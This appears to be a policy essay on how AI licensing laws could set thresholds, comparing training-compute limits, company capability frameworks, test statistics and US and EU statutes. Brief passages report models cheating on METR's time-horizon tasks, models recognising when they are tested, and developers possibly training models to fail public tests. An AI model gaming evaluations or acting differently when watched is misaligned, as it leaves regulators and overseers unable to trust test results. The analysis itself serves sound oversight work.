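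If reinforcement learning takes a large share of the compute, leaving it out of the count could change whether a model crosses the threshold. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 4 × 10^25 afterwards would cross 10^26 only if the law counted both. The simple formula for parameters and tokens doesn't work well for the second stage, because the model spends much of it writing attempts, many of which the developer throws away. An auditor would need the developer's records of how much text the model produced.

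Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the GPT-4 period, defended compute thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. But Epoch AI later concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. If so, a compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale from Ho and colleagues and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. This is only one pair of models, but both came from the same company and the gap in ability is not small.

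Compute used when people run a model, known as inference compute, is even harder to fit into a threshold. A user can have a model reason for longer, or produce a hundred answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. But at some point a model stops making good use of extra compute. A GPT-4-level model probably couldn't do much with 100,000 times the usual amount until researchers found better ways to use it. However, the paper also reproduces a chart in which gains did not level off as compute rose by a factor of 10,000. The chart comes from ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles.

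Adding inference compute to the total would make the threshold depend on how someone uses the model. A licensing authority can't know that before release, and two customers could run the same model with very different amounts of compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a second, lower threshold alongside the one at 10^26 might keep compute thresholds workable, but any lower threshold also covers more harmless models.

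A regulator could instead set the original threshold low enough to allow for later improvements. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten, because techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Using the factor of 20, a regulator worried about what 10^26 operations can produce would set the threshold at 5 × 10^24. By Bas's figures, this would have covered Google's PaLM 2 in 2023, as well as GPT-4.

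Heim and Koessler also expected such techniques to improve all models, and often the larger ones more, so the ranking by compute would mostly stay the same. They doubted that a model could skip several generations this way. It isn't clear that they were right. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 2.16 on the scale from Ho and colleagues, slightly above GPT-4.5. But the scale reduces ability to a single number and probably favours mathematics and reasoning, where models like o1-mini do best.

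### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student can reach a level of ability that would have taken far more compute to reach by training on ordinary text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, credits distillation with most of the reduction in the cost of running a model of a given ability. Developers also train new models on synthetic data (text written by other models), even when they aren't trying to copy a particular teacher.

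One way to count a student model's compute is to include only its own training, which is simple but ignores the teacher's contribution. Another is to add the compute the teacher used to write the training text. This makes little difference, because writing a token takes only about two operations per parameter. A teacher with 405 billion parameters would use about 8 × 10^23 operations to write a trillion tokens, roughly 2% of the compute used to train it in the earlier example.

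The third way adds all the compute used to train the teacher. Every student of a very large model would then be over the threshold, including students too weak to cause concern. A developer that used another company's model as the teacher might not know how much compute its training used.

None of these is satisfactory, but the first is probably the least bad for a compute threshold because the developer can work it out. With that choice, the threshold will miss some capable students. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation and the reuse of existing models could keep developers below regulatory thresholds entirely. A licensing authority could attach conditions to the teacher's licence, such as limits on how much output one customer may collect. These would work only while the developer controls access to the teacher, so they would fail once anyone can download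 its weights.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a filter

Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons is that small models often beat large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

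Hooker's examples are weaker than they look because they compare model size rather than compute. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the training text takes the same number of operations to train. The large models in her examples were also well below the legal thresholds. Falcon 180B, which much smaller models outperformed, used 2.8 × 10^24 operations, according to the figures in Bas. So her examples don't show that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can match one trained with more than 10^26. Later estimates of algorithmic progress support her argument better.

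Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but policymakers want to know when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably with scale, while others have improved erratically. Researchers also often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Hooker therefore sees no scientific justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over a higher or lower number.

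Heim and Koessler also accept that the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain. They choose between thresholds by comparing them with the compute used to train the most advanced models. In 2024, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only models beyond the existing frontier, one of 10^25 would have included the frontier itself, and one of 10^24 would have added a wide margin of safety. This is a sensible way to pick a number, but it is a judgement about how cautious to be and doesn't identify the point Hooker was asking for, at which models become dangerous.

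Their main reply is that she misjudges what the threshold is for. They want compute to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Tests would then help decide which safety measures each model needs. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins some risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site in detail only if it does.

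This answers several of Hooker's objections. She points out, for example, that under a compute threshold two models with equal compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. With compute as a filter, the regulator would examine both and could treat them differently. But nobody examines a dangerous model that used too little compute to be caught by the filter. The evidence on efficiency, distillation and inference compute all concerns such models, so it is a problem for Heim and Koessler's scheme as well.

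Licensing is also more demanding than notification and further testing, the uses of compute they mainly had in mind. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as protecting the model against theft during training, provided the developer could drop them if the model turned out to be safe. They are also more willing to accept heavier duties when a threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies. A licence to train could perhaps meet these conditions if the threshold stayed near the frontier and the authority quickly exempted models found to be harmless. Compute is much harder to defend as a permanent test of which finished models need permission.

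Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that moves automatically. Each year, regulators would look at the top 5% or 10% of models on an index that combined compute with tests of performance and specific risks. She argues that fixed limits suit stable, bell-shaped quantities such as babies' birth weights, and that compute is neither stable nor bell-shaped. The instability is the problem, because a skewed distribution wouldn't matter if a given amount of compute always meant the same level of risk.

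A percentile also requires a list of models to rank. If the list were every model on Hugging Face, the top 5% would include at least tens of thousands of models, and developers could push a model out of that group by uploading large numbers of trivial ones. A list of notable models would be more manageable, but someone would have to decide which models are notable.

Another proposed fix is to use effective compute, which is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. If efficiency had improved 3× a year for two years, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.8 × 10^26, and could cross a threshold that its raw count did not reach. But regulators would first have to agree on a measure of performance, and they could calculate effective compute only after training. Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now, though they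 think companies can use it internally.

### How many models are above the lines, and which way to move them

The two legal thresholds covered very few models at first. Of the nine models above 10^24 listed in Bas, only GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, was above the threshold the EU later adopted. According to Heim and Koessler, by July 2024 only Inflection-2 was officially reported to be above 10^25, although outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and a few others above that level. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

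According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 by February 2026, and compute for such runs grows about fivefold a year. Kumar and Manning forecast that 81 models will be above that line by the end of 2028. Crossing a threshold written for future models would then be fairly ordinary, and they warn that the number of models could strain regulators. Public counts depend heavily on outsiders' estimates, because many developers don't publish their compute.

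A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and too few at the same time. As compute budgets grow, more models exceed it, including some that regulators already understand well, which supports raising it. But better algorithms let other developers build equally capable models that stay below it, so there is also a case for lowering it. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold may not need to fall as fast as efficiency improves, because society may get better at defending itself against a given level of ability.

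Lowering the threshold could also be expensive. A training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024. If efficiency improves 6× a year, matching its result two years later would take 2.8 × 10^24 operations, which would have cost about $2 million at 2024 prices. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so the actual cost would be nearer $1 million, not counting staff and experiments. Many start-ups and some university groups could afford that. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, if software improves fast enough, novices could afford to train models that can help them develop biological weapons soon after leading models gain that ability. To avoid missing these developers, a licensing authority would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 operations as costs fell, and then license all of them.

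## Can tests of dangerous capability set the threshold?

A threshold based on capability wouldn't need updating each time training got cheaper. If the law covers any model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it applies whether the model cost $1 million or $70 million to train. Smith and Altman both preferred this kind of threshold in 2023, and both expected it to be harder to write. Several developers have since written capability thresholds for their own models. These are company policies that the developers can change, but they show how the idea works in practice.

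### Building a capability threshold

The drafter has to start by defining the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic set a much lower threshold in a draft bill that leaked in 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft refers to more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that could help someone cause a $5 billion blackout would count under Anthropic's draft but not under OpenAI's policy.

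The next step is to name the ability that would let someone cause the harm. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and the company can measure it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025, OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these conditions and removed it from its framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, lists harmful manipulation and loss of human control, but Microsoft is still researching how to test for them and has set no threshold for either. Altman had given the Senate persuasion as an example of a dangerous ability in May 2023, and nearly three years later neither company had a usable threshold for it.

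The drafter also needs a baseline, because a model adds danger only if it lets people do more harm than they could without it. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Microsoft compares the model with whatever is available now, including models that anyone can download. If a downloadable model already gives novices a lot of help and a new model gives them slightly more, the new model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Microsoft's. Microsoft's baseline therefore has the same weakness as any relative test, because it shifts as the available models improve.

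Someone then has to choose the tasks. Testers can't ask a novice to make a real pathogen, so they use substitute tasks. For example, OpenAI checks whether a model can supply critical information at each of five stages of creating a biological threat, including help with laboratory problems. A novice might still fail at the laboratory work even with all the right answers. A capability test is therefore also a proxy, though much closer to the harm than training compute is.

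Most published thresholds have no numerical pass mark. Microsoft's high level for weapons requires "meaningful uplift", and someone has to decide what counts as meaningful. Microsoft says that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the science is young. That is reasonable for a company regulating itself, but a developer facing a licensing law needs to know what result will bring its model under the law. A regulator could publish the tasks and the pass mark, but developers might then train their models to fail those tasks. The US government kept its 2026 cyber benchmark classified, which makes such training harder but also gives developers less notice.

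The last decision is how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools, time or further training. OpenAI uses the model's strongest settings, the best supporting software it has, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people keep finding better techniques. Microsoft's testers estimate what the model could do with the resources available to the attacker in each scenario. The same model might therefore be below the threshold for an amateur with a laptop and above it for a state with a team of engineers.

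Thorough testing matters more under a licensing law than under a company policy, because a developer that wants to avoid the licence has a reason to test weakly. As well as naming the dangerous capability, the law would have to specify a minimum testing effort, including the tools, the number of attempts and whether to fine-tune, and allow someone else to repeat the test.

### How Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic decide

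Microsoft starts with models that fall under frontier laws such as the EU's AI Act, whose scope depends partly on training compute. It screens them with benchmarks of six general abilities, including mathematical reasoning, tool use and software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities as early signs that a model might also have a dangerous one. It repeats the screening during and after pre-training, after later training, before release, and at least every six months.

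If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply. Testers try to elicit the dangerous abilities directly, and the company rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each ability that has a threshold. For weapons, a model is medium if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert with a known threat, high if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education, and critical if it makes the task significantly easier for a low-skilled person. High and critical ratings lead to further review and safeguards. Internal experts outside the development team decide whether to involve outside testers, and executives or their delegates make the final decision on release.

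Microsoft screens for general ability because it currently finds this the most useful early sign, and it plans to test for dangerous abilities more directly as methods improve. Nearly three years after Smith asked governments to replace compute with capability, his company still relied partly on compute to decide which models to screen, and on general benchmarks to decide which of those to examine for danger.

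Microsoft's screening rule for fine-tuned models looks too loose. It requires screening if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. On the figures that Williams and colleagues cite, most fine-tuning uses far less than that and would not trigger a new screening, although the six-monthly check should pick up some improvements in models already in scope.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical in either of two ways:

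- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, with preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can order closer study, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee.

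In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. The company reached this view after a few days of preliminary tests and some expert assessments. On 1 September, it decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

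OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this test, Astra did much better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

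This is strong evidence that Astra is good at hacking, but it is harder to tell whether Astra meets the written definition. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". The examples it published are a browser, a browser component and an operating system, and the framework doesn't say how many systems count as "many". The vagueness did little harm here because OpenAI erred on the side of caution, but a developer fighting a licence requirement would probably dispute the definition's wording.

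OpenAI can also change the rules and the staff behind such a decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

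Anthropic has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can help a capable team a lot without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. But whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how much help is enough, and Anthropic decided that itself.

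### What a test score can settle

Replacing these judgements with a numerical pass mark would make the rule clearer, but the numbers are less firm than they look. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. A later saved version of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

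If the law required a licence for any model that could finish at least half the time, ten runs each would be too few to show whether either version needed one, even though their success rates of 30% and 60% fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the later checkpoint, so both include 50%. They also overlap so much that the later checkpoint may be no better than the earlier version. If the success rates stayed the same, testers would need about 30 runs to show that the earlier version is below 50%, and a little over 100 to show that the later one is above it.

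The regulator therefore has to decide whether a model with an uncertain result needs a licence. Neither version needs one if the rule covers only models whose whole interval is above 50%, but both do if it exempts only models whose whole interval is below 50%. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra when it tightened controls because it could not rule out the Critical level. That approach seems the better default when the harm could be severe, and it gives developers a reason to pay for more test runs.

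A pass mark of half may also be too high, because a model can be dangerous without succeeding half the time. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97% of the time. At 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is still about 50%. Defenders might notice the early failures, which would lower these figures.

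Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can see and do. GPT-6 Astra, the released version of Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory. ARC-AGI-3 tests abstract problem-solving rather than dangerous ability, but scores on a cyber test could vary with the harness in the same way. If a score of 80% triggered the licence requirement, a gap like this would mean that the choice of harness decided whether the model needed a licence.

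A common harness is better for comparing developers, because everyone gets the same help. But a licensing authority mainly needs to know what a model can do when skilled people use it, which favours the harness that gets the best performance from it. The authority could require both scores and apply the pass mark to the higher one. It would then have to accept that a new harness could push an old, unchanged model over the threshold.

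The scoring rules can matter even more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

Microsoft's levels for autonomy show why this would be a problem for a threshold. A model that can do software tasks worth "a few hours" of human labour is rated medium, while one that can do a range of tasks worth "multiple days" is rated high. At eight hours a day, 11 hours is about a day and a half, which arguably falls between the two. The other estimates are about nine days and more than 33 days, both well into high. Microsoft doesn't say that it would use METR's measure, and its high level also requires the model to recover from complex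 errors. But any rule based on task length would need to specify how to score cheating. Counting it as failure makes sense for judging whether a model can do honest work, but a model's skill at getting around a test's rules may be relevant to whether it is dangerous.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player hacks into a prepared system to retrieve something hidden there. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Microsoft screens only with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, so by that standard the exercise went from usable to nearly obsolete in three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions several older safety tests that no longer distinguish between recent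 models, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones because the tests and graders keep changing.

A test can still be useful for a threshold after models reach the top score. If the tasks represent the dangerous ability, a score of 100% shows that the model has it, and a regulator doesn't need to know how far the ability extends beyond the test. Testers need new tasks if the existing ones are easier than the real thing, or if the law sets a higher level than the test can measure. New tests tend to be small. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench has 20 flaws, and a score of 15 out of 20 on a test of that size would have a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%.

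Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a reassuring result may not reflect how they behave in use.

### Testing a model that doesn't exist yet

A developer would need a licence to train a model before it could run these tests on it. For example, OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development, but the company didn't find out that Astra might be Critical until it had built and tested the model. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. If someone had stolen the model a month earlier, the finding would have come too late to protect it.

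A licence to train therefore needs a forecast. One option is to assume the worst about every new model. After the jump in its capture-the-flag scores, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach High. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues similarly advised regulators that it would be prudent to assume the next generation of the most advanced models could be dangerous enough to regulate. This is cautious, but the capability threshold then has little effect, because every developer near the frontier needs a licence to train regardless of how its last model scored.

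The authority could instead grant permission in stages and test checkpoints during training. Microsoft already screens models during pre-training. But a half-trained model hasn't had the later training that brings out many of its abilities, so a low score at that point is weak evidence that the finished model will lack dangerous ones. Testers would have to give each checkpoint some of this later training first, which would add cost and delay.

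Legislation could also require developers to justify a training run before starting it. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’* (Gupta), they include mandatory risk assessments before both training and deployment. An assessment before training would have to rely on earlier models and on some way of predicting how much better the new one will be.

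OpenAI's chief scientist offered a candidate for this in the same month. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity comes directly from a model's loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means that the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pre-training and predict it before a run much better than they can predict hacking ability. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity also reflects better pre-training methods.

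But Hooker's objection about predicting abilities from loss applies here too. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists some of the published figures, which are losses (the logarithm of perplexity). GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki acknowledged that it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A regulator could set a limit at 0.70 and know roughly when a training run would reach it, but wouldn't know which abilities the limit was preventing.

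Perplexity also measures only the results of pre-training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from training after that stage. A limit based on perplexity would have treated the two models as nearly equal. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare scores across companies. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

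OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations as the basis for a series of thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It concedes that applying such standards will take some judgement. Perplexity might work as an early warning within one company, where the text and the tokens stay the same. As a legal threshold across companies, it would need a common test set that developers hadn't trained on and someone trusted to run the test.

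### A cheap filter followed by tests

Microsoft and OpenAI both run inexpensive tests on many models and save expensive tests for a few. A licensing law could similarly use Heim and Koessler's compute filter to select models, then use capability tests to decide which of those need a licence.

The earlier invented example, with 100 models of which four are dangerous, shows what this could save. A low compute bar selected 60 models, three of them dangerous. Suppose testing costs $1 million per model, and the tests identify 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. A licence still costs $20 million.

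| | High bar, license all | Low bar, license all | Low bar, then test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models licensed | 2 | 3 | 2.7 on average |
| Harmless models licensed | 8 | 57 | about 3 |
| Cost to harmless models | $160 million | $1.14 billion | $114 million |

On these numbers, the two-stage rule catches more dangerous models than the high bar and costs developers of harmless models less. Half of the $114 million goes on testing and half on unnecessary licences. The filter can be crude because flagging a harmless model at that stage costs $1 million instead of $20 million.

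The result depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If they identify fewer than two-thirds of the dangerous models, the two-stage rule catches fewer than two on average, and the high bar alone does better. Weak elicitation could easily push the tests below that rate. The regulator could lower the pass mark to miss fewer dangerous models, but it would then license more harmless ones. Even if the tests wrongly flagged half of the harmless models, the total cost in this example would be about $630 million, well below the cost of licensing everything above the low bar.

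Splitting the rule also lets a developer calculate before training whether its model will have to be tested, even if it can't predict the result. If the statute gives it the power, the regulator can replace a test that is no longer useful without changing which developers have to submit models.

The timing problem becomes smaller but doesn't go away. The filter could trigger tests of checkpoints and the temporary precautions that Heim and Koessler accept. Tests of the finished model could then determine whether the developer needs a licence to release it. This works if the main danger comes from release or theft. If training itself could be dangerous, for example because the model might attack other computer systems, the authority would have to refuse permission based on the filter and a forecast.

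The filter still misses the biology tool in the example, but the regulator could use test results to improve the filter over time. Anderljung and colleagues expected that once regulators had identified some dangerous systems, they could recognise other training runs likely to produce the same abilities, even if those runs were not at the frontier. A filter might then use the training data or the model's purpose as well as the number of operations. But it would catch a dangerous type of model only after someone had found the first one.

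## What thresholds have laws and bills adopted?

Few of the laws and bills that single out advanced AI models would require a licence. Most make developers publish safety plans, test their models, report incidents or pay for audits. Their drafters still had to decide which models or companies to cover, and a licensing law could borrow the wording. But a loose definition that works for a reporting duty can be too burdensome for licensing.

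### The EU's presumption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the closest law to the plan Smith described in 2023, which uses compute as a proxy for capability until a better measure is available. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. According to a recital to the Act, this total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

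A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so a company planning a very large training run may have to notify the Commission before the run ends. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It doesn't need the Commission's approval to train or release the model.

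A provider can contest the classification by arguing, when it submits its notification, that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, so the classification stands if the Commission finds the argument insufficiently supported. Under a licensing law, the regulator would need a short deadline for deciding such challenges, because the developer couldn't proceed until it had an answer.

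The Commission can also classify a model that used fewer than 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII to the Act lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use
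- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end-users

Annex XIII doesn't say how much weight each criterion carries, and its only number is the figure for business users. This lets the Commission designate a capable model that took little compute to train, which a fixed compute threshold would miss. But a developer can't predict whether the Commission will designate its model, and nobody can count a model's users before its release. The annex might support a licence to continue selling a model, but it would be hard to use for a licence to train one.

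The Commission may raise or lower the 10^25 figure, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for such changes.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Microsoft's internal screening rule uses the same fraction. Both rules miss most fine-tuning, which takes far less compute.

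### How 10^26 became the American number

The 10^26 threshold entered US federal policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report on the training, security and testing of models above that threshold. It also directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, and 10^26 applied only until then.

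The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This sensibly covered specialised biology tools without including every mid-sized language model. The order set another threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second, and a 2024 Senate bill used the same capacity in its definition of a data centre. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

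The stopgap threshold remained in use after the order ended, and California's vetoed SB 1047 also used it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, like Hooker, see no scientific basis for the figure. The bill's supporters meant the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4 and Claude 3. Critics expected ordinary models to exceed it as prices fell, so an amendment limited the bill to models whose training compute had also cost at least $100 million.

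California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which became law. The codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which settles one of the problems that reasoning models created for counting training compute.

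SB 53 then sorts developers by size and gives large ones more duties. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Both tests would suit a licence to train fairly well. A company knows by January roughly what it earned the previous year, and because the law covers a company that "intends" to train such a model, it applies before the run is finished. But revenue is a blunt measure of an AI developer's size. The test counts all revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained one model above 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer, while a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no revenue would not. The numbers are also slow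 to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

New York adopted a similar definition through a longer process. A March 2025 draft published by the New York State Senate covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of them. The version the governor signed that December included a clause for models with compute costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and classed a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

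Lawmakers then rewrote the law before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with a new article. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the $500 million revenue test replaced the one based on compute spending. The final version follows California's law on which models are covered, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's definition has no distillation clause, so New York dropped its unusual attempt to cover small models that learn from large ones.

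The final RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). One section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement, renewed every two years, and paid a required share. This is close to licensing because a developer that hasn't complied has to stop, but it is still registration unless the office can turn down a complete statement, since the developer can comply by filing and paying.

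Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of the three, only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A Utah bill with the same two thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million, passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. The White House had written to the Senate's majority leader to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

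### The federal proposals

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by 1 December 2026. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and SB 53's method of counting, and adds two higher tiers for larger companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the duties for each tier. Companies in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

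| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

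The bill would license verifiers, while frontier developers could proceed without a licence. Its nearest equivalent to a developer's licence is the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

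SB 53 uses the same figures, and both texts set a baseline by excluding information that people could already find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Information therefore isn't excluded just because a rival's model already gives it out, whereas under Microsoft's company policy it might be. The FRONTIER Act weakens this rule slightly by counting help with weapons only if it "is not publicly available", since a developer could argue that help from any downloadable model is public.

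The official who would run the system, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The power to raise it is still useful as more harmless models pass 10^26, but Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it.

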